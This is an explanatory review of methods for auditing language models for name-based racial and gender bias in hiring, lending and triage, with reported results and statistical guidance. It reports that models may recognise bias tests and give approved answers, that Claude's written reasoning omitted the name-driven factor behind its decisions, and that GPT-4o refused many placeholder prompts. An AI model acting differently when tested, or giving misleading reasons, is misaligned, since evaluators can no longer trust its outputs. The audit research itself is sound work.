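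None of the 36 planned comparisons, which covered four groups, three formats and three domains, was significant after correction. In hiring, Black names were rated 0.047 points higher than White names (95% interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half of Lukk's 0.09. In lending, the difference was almost the same, at 0.045 points, so a small advantage for Black names in ratings is still plausible. For hiring, an equivalence test excluded an advantage as large as Lukk's. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the difference was 0.2 percentage points, although the approval rate of 56% left plenty of room for a gap to appear.

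Vohra and Ravikiran's planned ranking data could not rule out a penalty as large as the 0.067 positions that Lukk reported for Asian claimants. After seeing this, they added 12,000 ranked places for hiring, and the combined data excluded any penalty for Black names above 0.052 positions. This only partly answers Lukk, because the new test compared Black and White names, for which Lukk had also found no ranking penalty. In lending and triage, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.132 and 0.232 positions respectively, so a penalty of the size Lukk found remains possible there.

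Vohra and Ravikiran also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to check that their analysis would find them.

| Planted difference | Difference found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The two larger planted disparities were distinguishable from zero, but the two smaller ones, which are closer in size to the effects in dispute, were not. These results show that the study would have detected a large penalty. The equivalence tests are better evidence on whether there is a small one.

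The reversal may depend on Lukk's materials. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave their five models the original requests for aid, Black claimants again did better in ratings and Asian claimants worse in rankings, but both intervals included zero, so this is only weak support. Part of the reversal may also have come from forbidding ties, since Vohra and Ravikiran's own hiring, lending and triage prompts allowed them.

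Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The study therefore supports the claim that order mattered about as much as any demographic effect, but not that it mattered more. Order would also create a noticeable gap only if one group were listed first much more often than another. If one group was listed first in 40% of the rankings and another in 20%, order would add only about 0.02 positions to the gap between them.

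These results apply to very short prompts that asked for numbers without any explanation. Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, was switched off for four of the five models and set to the minimum the provider allowed for Gemini. Companies may use longer instructions and leave reasoning on. In an exploratory rerun of two models with reasoning, the advantage of Black names in hiring ratings fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. Each domain had only 12 profiles, but leaving out each one in turn changed no main estimate by more than 0.02 standard deviations, so no single unusual application drove the main results.

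### When a model recognises the test

An audit may not show how a model treats real applicants if the model responds differently to prompts that look like bias tests. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports early evidence that this happens with gender, possibly because models learn to link patterns common in fairness tests with socially desirable answers.

Lukk considers this a possible reason for the equal splits. The models may have identified the test and given the approved answer, or they may have learned to treat people equally in prompts of this kind without identifying their purpose. They may also have split the money equally because identical requests deserve identical amounts.

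Lukk argues that the models were not simply treating similar requests alike, citing tests in which the requests differed only in the cause of the hardship. The median model split the money equally in just 3% of these tests. But the cause of hardship, unlike a name, is arguably relevant to how much help someone should get. A better comparison would change a detail that is irrelevant to the decision and unrelated to race or gender.

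Vohra and Ravikiran made that comparison by giving four copies of an application different hobbies or neighbourhoods. In separate sessions, they showed the models the earlier prompts and asked what each was for, as either a multiple-choice or an open-ended question.

| Applications in the ranking | All four tied | Called a bias test, multiple choice | Called a bias test, own words |
|---|---|---|---|
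| Identical, names from four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Identical, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different, names from four races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different, names from one group (placebo) | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models tied otherwise identical applications whether the names or the hobbies differed, so the ties are not evidence of a hidden racial preference. They are not evidence of fairness either, because the prompt allowed equal ranks and the applications were equally good. A model that favours one group when applications differ in other ways could still tie applications that differ only in name.

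The study also does not show whether the models tied the applications because the applications were identical or because they looked like a test. The models called the hobby version a bias test just as often as the version with different names, so the two possible causes always occurred together. Separating them would require identical applications that the models do not call a test, or different applications that they do call a test.

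How often a model seems to recognise a test depends heavily on the format of the question. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of the options, the models chose it for 74% of the placebo rankings, which contained no demographic comparison. When they answered in their own words, they described only 5% of the same rankings that way, so listing the option evidently suggested the answer. Even a correct answer shows only that the model can identify the test when asked, not that recognising it affected the ranking.

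### A gap from unequal applications

The largest gap Vohra and Ravikiran found came from a mistake in their own design. In a side experiment on prompt wording, White names averaged a rating of 3.43 and Black names 3.01 under one of the new wordings. The raw difference of −0.32 standard deviations was far larger than any demographic effect in the main study, and it seemed to show that rewording the prompt had biased the models against Black applicants.

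The two groups had appeared on different applications. This can happen when a researcher assigns names in a regular pattern. If a list alternates between Black and White names and is assigned in order to 12 applications, every odd-numbered application gets only Black names, because 12 is an even number. A similar pattern had put the Black names on weaker applications. Even under the original wording, the applications with Black names averaged 2.96 and those with White names 3.39.

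When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the groups on the same applications, the change due to the new wording was −0.01. When they reassigned the names so that each application had the same number from every group, the change was +0.01. The main experiment had avoided this imbalance by putting every name on every application.

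## How wording and context change the gap

The wording around the résumé can change the gap even when the candidate order and answer format are fixed. For example, "Should we interview this candidate?" and "Would you invite this candidate to an interview?" are requests for the same decision. If a model favours group A under one wording and group B under the other, neither result describes how it treats the groups in general.

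Other changes give the model a different task. The instruction "only accept the top 10%" should lower the number of interviews for everyone, but it gives no reason to treat two equally qualified candidates differently. A gap that appears only under this instruction may be a real effect for employers who use it. If the prompt tells the model to favour one group, a model that produces a gap is doing what the user asked.

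*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), another audit of résumé evaluation, blames part of the conflicting evidence on studies that test only one condition.

### Rewording the same request

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers without changing the gap. If a model selects 60% of group A and 55% of group B for interviews under one wording, and 70% and 65% under another, it is sensitive to wording, but the gap is 5 percentage points both times.

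*A Dutch Benchmark to Assess Social Bias in LLMs* (Burema, Schuth and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two smaller models on hiring prompts in Dutch. Some prompts stated gender and country of origin, and others conveyed them through first names. All four models showed some bias and were sensitive to how the prompts were written. Such sensitivity could affect the overall hiring rate, the gap or both.

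In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) compared the race and gender gaps under their main prompt with those under four alternatives that had much the same meaning. The gaps varied modestly, in many cases by no more than one would expect from estimation error. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that rewording the prompt left the gap almost unchanged once they compared the groups on the same applications.

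A gap that persists when the prompt is reworded is probably not caused by one particular phrase, but it may still come from the unrepresentative names or unusual task that every version shares. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* therefore goes a little too far in arguing that such robustness points to the models' training or alignment as the source of the disparities.

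Some instructions fall between a paraphrase and a new task. Keita and colleagues asked for each salary estimate three times: "based on the name only", based on the name and pronouns, and based on the entire profile. The model received the full résumé every time. The gap in favour of the male version was larger under the name-only instruction in eight of the ten combinations of model and recruiter role, by $768 to $2,784. For Mistral in the ordinary recruiter role, it rose from $2,088 to $4,846. For Llama, the gap was smaller under the name-only instruction in both roles, though only one of the two differences was statistically significant.

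A user who asks for a salary based only on a name is more or less asking for a stereotype, so Keita and colleagues treat the name-only instruction as a stress test. Their estimates for the entire profile are the better guide to ordinary use.

### 820 templates, five wordings

The best-known evidence that name gaps depend on the prompt comes from An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*. They asked five older models (GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2) to write an email telling a job applicant the outcome of their application. The prompt did not state the outcome, so the model had to choose one. The researchers used 300 first names, 50 for each combination of three ethnic groups and two genders, and collected more than two million emails.

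Across all templates, the groups with the highest and lowest acceptance rates differed by only 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Hispanic men's names had the lowest rate in most models. An and colleagues chose the most distinctive names for each group, so social class may explain part of these differences.

An and colleagues made 820 templates by combining five phrasings with 41 job settings and four levels of qualification (highly qualified, somewhat qualified, not qualified or not specified). Their main results pool the five phrasings and compare jobs and qualifications, so their evidence that the models are prompt-sensitive is mostly about context rather than wording.

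Context sometimes had a large effect. Mistral 7B accepted over 98% of applicants described as highly qualified and under 1% of those described as not qualified, which left almost no room for a gap at either level. The table shows its acceptance rates for applicants described as "somewhat qualified".

| Names | Women | Men | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42.9% | 52.8% | +9.9 points |
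| Black | 51.2% | 48.6% | −2.6 points |
| Hispanic | 51.1% | 45.1% | −6.0 points |
| Average | 48.4% | 48.9% | +0.4 points |

An audit that averaged over the three groups would have found almost no gender gap in this condition, although White women were accepted far less often than White men.

The racial gap also changed direction in Llama 2 13B. With the same names and jobs, Black names had an advantage of 1.5 points when the prompt did not mention qualifications, and White names had an advantage of 3.6 points when it described the applicant as "somewhat qualified". It isn't obvious which result to report, because employers usually know more about an applicant than either prompt provides.

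### Adding a real company

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most race and gender gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still worked when the prompt looked more like one an employer might write.

The study used real information technology résumés and changed the name, email address and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. The model was asked whether to interview the candidate and answered yes or no. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement on fairness. One explicitly prohibited discrimination in favour of historically disadvantaged groups as well as against them.

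The realistic version added a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and, for some companies, job locations. Some versions also told the model to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. The next table gives the racial gap for the four open-weight models, averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means Black candidates got more interviews.

| Model | Gap, bare prompt | Gap, Meta context | Interviewed, bare prompt | Interviewed, Meta context |
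|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.0 points | 11.6 points | 87% | 40% |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 points | 10.3 points | 86% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.4 points | 2.1 points | 95% | 80% |

Karvonen and Marks report a largest gap of 12 points, averaged over the four instructions. The gap for a single instruction reached 14.9 points in Mistral. With the same model and company description, another instruction produced a gap of only 4.1 points. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favoured women.

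The commercial models behaved similarly, but the answer format also mattered. Some versions required the model to write a sentence or two of reasoning before its decision.

| Model | Bare prompt | Meta context | Meta context, with reasoning | Meta context, reasoning and top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.2 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

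Karvonen and Marks conclude that reasoning eliminated the gap and that the demand for selectivity brought it back. Gemini's results fit this conclusion well, but GPT-4o's fit it poorly, because the model still favoured Black candidates under all four instructions when it reasoned, and the selectivity instruction hardly changed the gap in points. For Claude, the first two columns come from Sonnet 4 and the last two from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the drop from 8.9 to 2.4 may partly reflect the change of model.

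In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés from that setting on which the decision changed with the name, and found no mention of race or gender in the model's written reasoning. In one case, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" on the grounds that her experience in government and the military was transferable, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mainly in those fields.

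### Removing race and gender inside the model

Since instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal values directly. They used affine concept editing, which relies on the observation that models often represent a concept as a direction, meaning that the internal values shift in a consistent way when the concept is present.

They found the directions with a separate set of short invented scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions. At each layer, they averaged the internal values over texts about White people and over texts about Black people. Call these averages r(W) and r(B). The race direction u is the difference between them, with each entry divided by its standard deviation σ so that a few very variable entries do not dominate:

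u = [r(W) − r(B)] / σ, rescaled to length 1

To see where any set of values v lies along this direction, one multiplies the matching entries of v and u and adds the results, written v · u. The neutral point b is halfway between the two group averages:

b = ½ × [r(W) · u + r(B) · u]

The gender direction comes from the same procedure with texts about men and women. While the model processes a résumé, the edit moves every set of internal values to the neutral point on both directions:

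new v = v − (v · u(race) − b(race)) × u(race) − (v · u(gender) − b(gender)) × u(gender)

In an invented example with two internal values and only the race direction, u is (0.6, 0.8). The average position along u is 4 for White names and 2 for Black names, so the midpoint b is 3. A résumé with a White name produces the values (4, 2), so its position is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The edit subtracts (4 − 3) × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (3.4, 1.2), which has position 3. A résumé with a Black name that started at 2 would also end at 3. The edit leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged, so most of the information about the candidate survives. With two directions, the result is exact only if the race and gender directions are at right angles to each other.

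Karvonen and Marks applied the edit at every layer and every token. They chose the midpoint because the simpler method of setting the position to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. With the midpoint, scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point in Mistral and Gemma 2, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma 3 models.

In the Meta context, the average racial gap fell to 0.6 points or less in all four models. The largest remaining average gap was 2.4 points in favour of women, in Mistral, down from 6.8. The paper describes the remaining gaps as always below 2.5 points, but this is true only of the averages, as gaps of up to 5.4 points remained under single instructions.

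The edit also changed how many people got interviews. In Mistral, the rate for White candidates stayed at about 33% and the rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%, as one would expect from removing an advantage. In Gemma 3 12B, both rates rose to 67%, from 48% for White candidates and 59% for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but removing an advantage for Black candidates cannot explain why more of them got interviews, so the edit must also have changed something else about the decision.

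### Whether the context revealed the gap or created it

The editing experiment does not show whether the models were biased all along and the bare tests hid it, or whether the added context created the gap. In either case, the model would have to tell the groups apart to treat them differently, so removing the difference between the groups would remove the gap.

The experiment does support the view that the gap arose because the models responded to the candidate's apparent group. The researchers derived the directions from other texts, yet the edit worked on real résumés, and it would not be expected to remove a gap caused by an accident of prompt format. A second test adds support, and because it used résumés without names, the spelling or rarity of a first name cannot explain its result. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous résumés and added membership of an alumni network from either Howard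 or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or Georgetown or Emory. Mistral and Gemma 3 12B each favoured the Black institutions by 7.6 points. After the edit, they favoured the other two, by about 1 point in Mistral and 2 in Gemma 3 12B.

Social class may still contribute, because the averages for Black and White texts differ in everything the names suggest, not only race. Karvonen and Marks also do not report the same edit with random directions, the control that Nayeem and Rafiei used in their experiment on tokens.

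Part of the gap may have been present in the bare test without showing up in the results. With the bare prompts, the open-weight models gave interviews to 83% to 96% of candidates, depending on the model and instruction, which left few decisions close enough for a name to change. If candidates' underlying scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups creates a gap of 12 percentage points when half the candidates pass, but only about 3 when 95% pass.

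The same arithmetic can be used to estimate roughly how much of the change the lower interview rate explains. Mistral's gap of 2.0 points at an interview rate of 87% corresponds to a shift of about 0.09 standard deviations. At the 40% rate in the Meta context, that shift would produce a gap of about 3.5 points, but the measured gap was 11.6. Gemma 3 12B slightly favoured White candidates in the bare prompt, so a lower interview rate cannot explain its 10-point gap in the other direction. In these two models, the context seems to have strengthened the response to the names or created a new one.

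GPT-4o's results under the selectivity instruction look different. The gap was 3.9 points when about 80% of candidates got interviews and 4.6 when about 20% did. Both gaps correspond to nearly the same shift in underlying scores, so stricter selection need not have made the model more sensitive to race. But Black candidates were 5% more likely than White candidates to get an interview at the higher selection rate and 26% more likely at the lower one.

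The company descriptions themselves are a plausible cause of the larger gaps. Karvonen and Marks suspected Meta's language about diversity, but found gaps of similar size after deleting the text from the heading "Accessibility and engagement at Meta" onwards. That deletion left in earlier phrases such as "Give people a voice" and "Serve everyone". General Motors also tells staff to "Be Inclusive", and Palantir wants "a wide range of backgrounds". The models favoured Black and female candidates with all three companies' descriptions, but none of the descriptions was free of such language.

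The anti-bias instructions could also have contributed. Every realistic prompt in the published results includes an instruction that mentions race, so the study shows that gaps persist despite the instructions, but not whether the instructions made them smaller or larger. Testing a company description with no reference to inclusion, with and without an anti-bias instruction, would separate these explanations. Recording the model's probability of answering yes would also show whether a small preference already exists in the bare prompt.

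### Inclusive and exclusionary advertisements

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied this kind of language by writing 20 pairs of job advertisements, each pair for the same job title. One version used inclusive phrases, such as "candidates from underrepresented backgrounds welcome", and the other used phrases that can hint at exclusion, such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style".

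Six small open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then played one of two roles. As a recruiter, the model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it would recommend the job to a candidate. As a job seeker, it rated its interest in the job. The prompt stated the person's race directly instead of implying it through a name. The table compares each group's average score with that of White people.

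| Group | Recruiter, inclusive | Recruiter, exclusionary | Job seeker, inclusive | Job seeker, exclusionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +1.29 | +0.09 | +0.37 | −0.54 |
| Hispanic | +1.22 | +0.25 | +0.41 | −0.15 |
| Asian | +1.10 | +0.53 | +0.32 | −0.07 |

The advertisement's wording moved every racial gap in the same direction but reversed the gap only in the job-seeker role. In the recruiter role, exclusionary language lowered non-White candidates' scores more than White candidates' scores, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe as a penalty, but White candidates still had the lowest average of all. The penalty is clear in one model, Mistral, which rated non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones. Gemma 3 was at the other extreme, rating non-White candidates up to 2.03 points higher than White ones under inclusive language.

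Kitahara and Yamaguchi also ran the job-seeker role without stating a race. The average interest was 8.18 for inclusive advertisements and 7.45 for exclusionary ones, a drop of 0.73. For Black job seekers, the drop was 1.60, and they attribute the extra 0.87 to the racial label. The label raised interest in the inclusive jobs by 0.30, about a third of the extra drop, and lowered interest in the exclusionary jobs by 0.57.

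These are clear examples of conditional effects, because the advertisement gives the model a reason to consider race. An employer that welcomes underrepresented candidates may be a better match for a Black applicant, and it may be good advice to avoid a workplace that hints at exclusion. But the same response would be harmful if a job-matching service used it to decide which vacancies people see.

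The effects would probably be smaller on a real résumé where only the name suggests race. Besides race, the recruiter prompt gave the model almost no information about the candidate, only that they were looking for new opportunities.

Women also scored 0.13 points lower than men when the advertisements used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", but 0.42 points higher when they used words such as "supportive". The jobs differed too, for example sales strategist in the first group and patient care coordinator in the second. Most of the difference remained when the job titles were hidden, but the descriptions were still of different work, so occupational stereotypes may explain the result as much as tone does.

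### Stereotypes that form during the task

Context can also produce a gap between groups that the model has never encountered. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago had 15 models play a hiring game. Every candidate belonged to one of four invented ethnic groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and all candidates were equally likely to succeed in every job. Each model assigned candidates to jobs and learned after each decision whether the hire had succeeded.

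The models nonetheless began to sort the groups into different jobs, and to a much greater degree than people who had played the same game. OpenAI's o3 separated the groups most sharply. Within a model family, newer and larger models with stronger reasoning tended to be more biased.

The researchers attribute this to too little exploration. For example, an employer might hire one doctor from each of four groups and then always return to the group with the best success rate so far. Even if every hire has the same 50% chance of success, there is an 87.5% chance that some of the first four doctors will succeed and others will fail. The employer will then never hire again from a group whose first doctor failed, because that group's success rate stays at zero while the rate of any group whose first doctor succeeded stays above zero.

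This pattern can arise without any association from pretraining, since the group names were invented. A real hiring system that receives feedback on its past choices could show the same pattern, so it is not an artefact in the sense used here either. However, the experiment used explicit group labels. For a similar pattern to arise from names alone, a model would first have to sort people by their names.

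An ordinary correspondence audit would miss such a gap because it sends each application separately and never tells the model how earlier hires turned out. To detect it, an auditor would have to run many long sequences of decisions with random feedback. The favoured group may differ between sequences, so the average across them could be close to zero even if every sequence ended with a strong preference.

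## Controls and statistics that separate a name effect from a prompt effect

Wording, candidate order and context can all change a score gap, so an auditor who finds one has to work out how much of it comes from the names. Most of that work is choosing which prompts to send, because statistics can rarely fix a comparison between groups whose prompts differed in more than the names.

### The audit in order

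Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model rates applicants with Black names differently from applicants with White names. The table lists the controls in the order the auditor would add them.

| Control | Explanation it tests | What the outcome means |
|---|---|---|
| Put every name on every profile in every template | One group had stronger applications or a more favourable prompt | A gap that disappears on shared profiles came from the way the auditor assigned the names |
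| Put each group in each position equally often | The model prefers a place in the list | A gap that follows the position and not the name is a position effect |
| Allow ties | The prompt forced the model to choose | A gap that appears only without ties matters only where the real system forbids them |
| Repeat identical prompts | Answers vary at random | If repeats differ as often as prompts with different names, changes in single answers say little about names |
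| Compare names within one group (placebo contrast) | Any change of name moves the score | A gap between groups should exceed the gaps within them |
| Make edits unrelated to identity | The model is sensitive to any change in the text | Equally large changes point to general instability |
| Remove the name | Something other than the name carries the gap | A gap that remains comes from other text or from an error in the data |
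| Plant a known disparity | The audit could not have detected a gap | If the audit misses it, a finding of no gap means little |

Crossing every name with every profile and template takes many calls but costs little. With 50 names per group, 40 profiles and five templates, the auditor sends 10,000 prompts per group. In the Chilean surname study, Abdullah X paid $3.08 for 8,256 usable responses. At that rate, the 20,000 prompts for two groups would cost about $7.50. Longer résumés or more expensive models would raise the price.

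Before looking at scores, the auditor should count how often each group appears with each profile, template and position. That count would have revealed the false gap in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment on wording. For rankings of four candidates, the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC put every group in every position once. If the candidates also differ in quality, each group needs to appear equally often at each quality level.

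Because a tie can hide a slight preference, the auditor should also record the model's probabilities where a provider reveals them.

### Repeating the same prompt

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model that makes a series of decisions about a patient changes a decision when the prompt stays the same. They ran it ten times on each of 16 invented cases. Two runs of the same case disagreed on a yes-or-no decision 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

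They call this rate the instability floor. It is the right comparison for a flip rate, the share of decisions that change when only the person's group changes. With one run for each group, the relationship for a single case is:

expected flip rate = average floor of the two groups + (difference in the probability of yes)²

Suppose a model says yes to an application 50% of the time under a group A name and 60% under a group B name. Two runs with the same name disagree 50% of the time for group A and 48% for group B, so the average floor is 49%. The expected flip rate between a group A name and a group B name is 50%. The 10-point gap adds only 1 point to the flip rate, so a flip rate close to the floor is poor evidence of equal treatment. The direction of the flips is much more informative, because the share of cases that favour group B minus the share that favour group A is 10 points on average,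 which is the full gap.

A small pilot by Bellibatlu and colleagues illustrates the opposite mistake. When the researchers described the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, 6 of 24 decisions changed, which might have looked like bias. But 5 changed when they repeated the original description word for word. The comparison was imperfect because they had reworded one step of the original prompt after a refusal.

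At temperature zero, three of the four models the researchers ran locally became completely consistent, while a model they accessed through an online service still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons. Temperature zero also changes what the audit measures. If a name moves the probability of yes from 49% to 51%, sampled decisions hardly change, but at temperature zero the decision on that application changes from no to yes every time. An auditor should therefore use the employer's temperature setting.

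Noise is also easy to underestimate when an audit has more than two groups. The difference between the highest and lowest of six random scores is on average 2.25 times the difference between two random scores, because six scores offer more chances for an extreme one. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and read it as a substantial disparity, though chance would produce nearly all of it. The correct comparison is with the spread across six repeated runs.

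Repeating a prompt measures only how stable the model's output is under that prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models to rate second-language learners, explains that agreement between runs generalises only to the same prompt and model. Even a thousand repeats of one template with one name therefore do not show how the model responds to other templates or names.

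### Placebo names and edits unrelated to identity

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether résumé search models respond to race and gender or to any change in the text. They tested four models that rank résumés by their similarity to a job advertisement, using 100 first names for each combination of two races and two genders. They took the five highest-ranked résumés for each job, edited them, and counted how many fell out of the top five.

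Changing the name on a résumé to suggest another race or gender removed the résumé from the top five 46% of the time on average. Changing it to another name from the same group, roughly matched for frequency, had a very similar effect. In one model, mistral-embed, replacing the line breaks with spaces removed 72.76% of the top five résumés, more than changing the name did. Most of the disruption can therefore be explained without race or gender.

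But this measure counts every résumé that drops out, regardless of which group benefits, so it can miss a consistent preference. In mistral-embed, changing a man's name to a woman's removed a résumé from the top five 63% of the time, while the reverse change did so only 28% of the time. If names only added noise, the two figures would be about equal. The model seems to have preferred men's names, which the average of 46% does not show.

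The spacing result may overstate how much formatting affects rankings, because the measure ranks an edited résumé against unedited ones. A format that lowers every résumé's similarity by the same amount would look very disruptive, even though the ranking might hardly change if all applicants used it.

A placebo contrast should therefore have a direction, like the main comparison. One way is to keep each name's scores, shuffle the group labels among the names, and recalculate the gap after each shuffle. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the particular choice of names is an unlikely explanation. Three names per group are too few for this test, because there are only 20 ways to assign the labels and even the most extreme result has a two-sided p-value of 2/20, or 0.10. Making more model calls can't lower that minimum to the usual threshold of 0.05.

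### Removing the name

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) removed names in a study of Japanese hiring, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Candidates with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average.

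A privacy filter then replaced every name with a placeholder. In this analysis, removing the names reduced women's advantage by 0.135 points, from 0.139 to 0.004. An instruction to ignore the candidate's name and gender reduced the gap by only 0.023 points, which was not statistically significant.

The male and female résumés in Hoffstedde and colleagues' study differed only in the name, so the gap had to disappear once the filter replaced the names. Any remaining difference was noise, as the paper acknowledges. Hoffstedde and colleagues regard the result as evidence that the name is the main source of information about gender, but it cannot show whether the models responded to gender or to something else about the names. It does confirm that the researchers had not accidentally given women better résumés.

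The identical prompts are also a useful measure of noise. Although the temperature was zero, about 17% of the pairs received different scores.

Name removal is more informative on real résumés, which may also contain pronouns, women's colleges or membership of a Black professional association. If a gap of 0.08 falls to 0.05 when the names are removed, the rest of the text accounts for most of the gap. If it falls to zero, the other cues have no detectable effect without a name, although they could still strengthen a name's effect.

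An auditor may also want to know whether one group gains or the other loses, which requires a baseline without names that uses the same prompts as the named applications. For example, *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of academic peer review, describes 400,000 responses with author names and 2,500 without, all from the same five prompts. Even with matched prompts, a placeholder for the name can itself affect the answer. GPT-4o refused 42% of the Japanese requests that contained one, so the estimates without names had to leave it out. Models may also score any named applicant differently from an anonymous one, as Qwen did in the Chilean study.

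### Planting a known disparity

When an audit finds no gap, the auditor needs to know whether the audit could have detected one. The simplest check is to add a fixed amount about as large as the disputed effect, such as 0.08 points, to every recorded score for one group and repeat the analysis. The estimated gap should rise by the same amount, and the audit should be able to distinguish a gap of that size from zero.

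Adding points to the recorded scores tests only the analysis. To test the prompts as well, the auditor can tell the model to add a point for names from one group. If no gap appears, the model may not recognise the group from the names, may not follow the instruction, or may give answers too coarse to show a difference. Any of these problems would also weaken a finding of no gap in the main audit.

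### A model of the score

Once the scores are in, the auditor can describe each one as a sum:

score = mean + group effect + name effect + profile effect + template effect + group-by-template interaction + noise

The table works through one invented score on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average score across the audit | 70.0 |
| Group effect | Average difference for names from this group | +1.0 |
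| Name effect | How this name differs from others in its group | −0.4 |
| Profile effect | How strong this application is | +6.0 |
| Template effect | How generous this wording is to everyone | −2.0 |
| Group-by-template interaction | Extra advantage of the group under this wording | +0.5 |
| Noise | Change from one run to the next | +0.9 |
| Score | | 76.0 |

The score gap is the difference between the two group effects. Complete crossing removes profile and template effects from the gap because both groups have the same profiles and templates. It cannot remove name effects, because each name belongs to only one group. If the White names happen to include two that the model rates unusually highly, their advantage becomes part of the estimated gap.

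The auditor therefore needs to treat names as a sample, because the question is how a language model treats Black and White applicants in general, and another auditor could reasonably have chosen different names. A mixed-effects model does this by estimating the group effect as a fixed quantity and treating the name effects as random draws, whose spread it also estimates. Profiles need the same treatment, as do templates if the auditor wants to generalise beyond the wordings tested.

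*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies a similar statistical model to ratings by language models in general. It treats test items and paraphrases of the prompt as samples, but treats the choice of language model as fixed because researchers usually select models deliberately. In two applications, on safety ratings and political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included the other sources of variation. In the safety ratings, the choice of rating model accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score and prompt wording for less than 0.5%, so an auditor cannot assume that wording is the main problem. Messing recommends a small pilot to find out which sources matter.

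A mixed-effects model helps only if it contains the right terms. Hoffstedde and colleagues included a random effect for each pair of male and female names. Both names in a pair share that effect, so it cancels out of the gender gap and does not account for individual names that the language model happens to rate highly. The interval around the gap of 0.162 points, from 0.121 to 0.203, may therefore be too narrow.

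### How many names an audit needs

The effect of treating names as a sample is easy to calculate. Let K be the number of names per group and N the number of calls per group. Let s be the standard deviation of the name effects within a group, and e the standard deviation of the noise in a single call. Ignoring the other terms, the standard error (SE) of the gap is given by:

SE² = 2s²/K + 2e²/N

Each part contains a 2 because the gap is the difference between two averages, and both add uncertainty. Suppose the gap is 0.08 points, s is 0.10, e is 1 and N is 10,000. The gap divided by its standard error is z, which must exceed about 1.96 for conventional statistical significance.

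| Analysis | 2s²/K | 2e²/N | SE | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring variation between names | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.014 | 5.7 |
| Five names per group | 0.0040 | 0.0002 | 0.065 | 1.2 |
| Fifty names per group | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.024 | 3.3 |

The same gap looks overwhelming if the auditor ignores which name each call used, but it is indistinguishable from zero if the analysis accounts for names and there are only five per group. Even with unlimited calls, five names per group would give a z of only about 1.3, because the term that depends on K would not shrink. Under these assumptions, the auditor needs 14 names per group for z to reach 1.96, and 33 for an 80% chance of a significant result.

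Collecting more data without adding names can make the analysis more misleading. With five names and 10,000 calls per group, a 95% confidence interval that doesn't account for variation between names would contain the true gap only about 33% of the time. With 100,000 calls, it would do so about 11% of the time, because the interval narrows while the error due to the names remains. Messing reports the same pattern in simulations of ratings in general.

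The result depends heavily on s. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the standard deviation between names was only 0.004 of the outcome's standard deviation. With s at 0.004 in the example, even five names per group would give a z of 5.6. But the auditor cannot know s in advance, and a few names give only a rough estimate of it.

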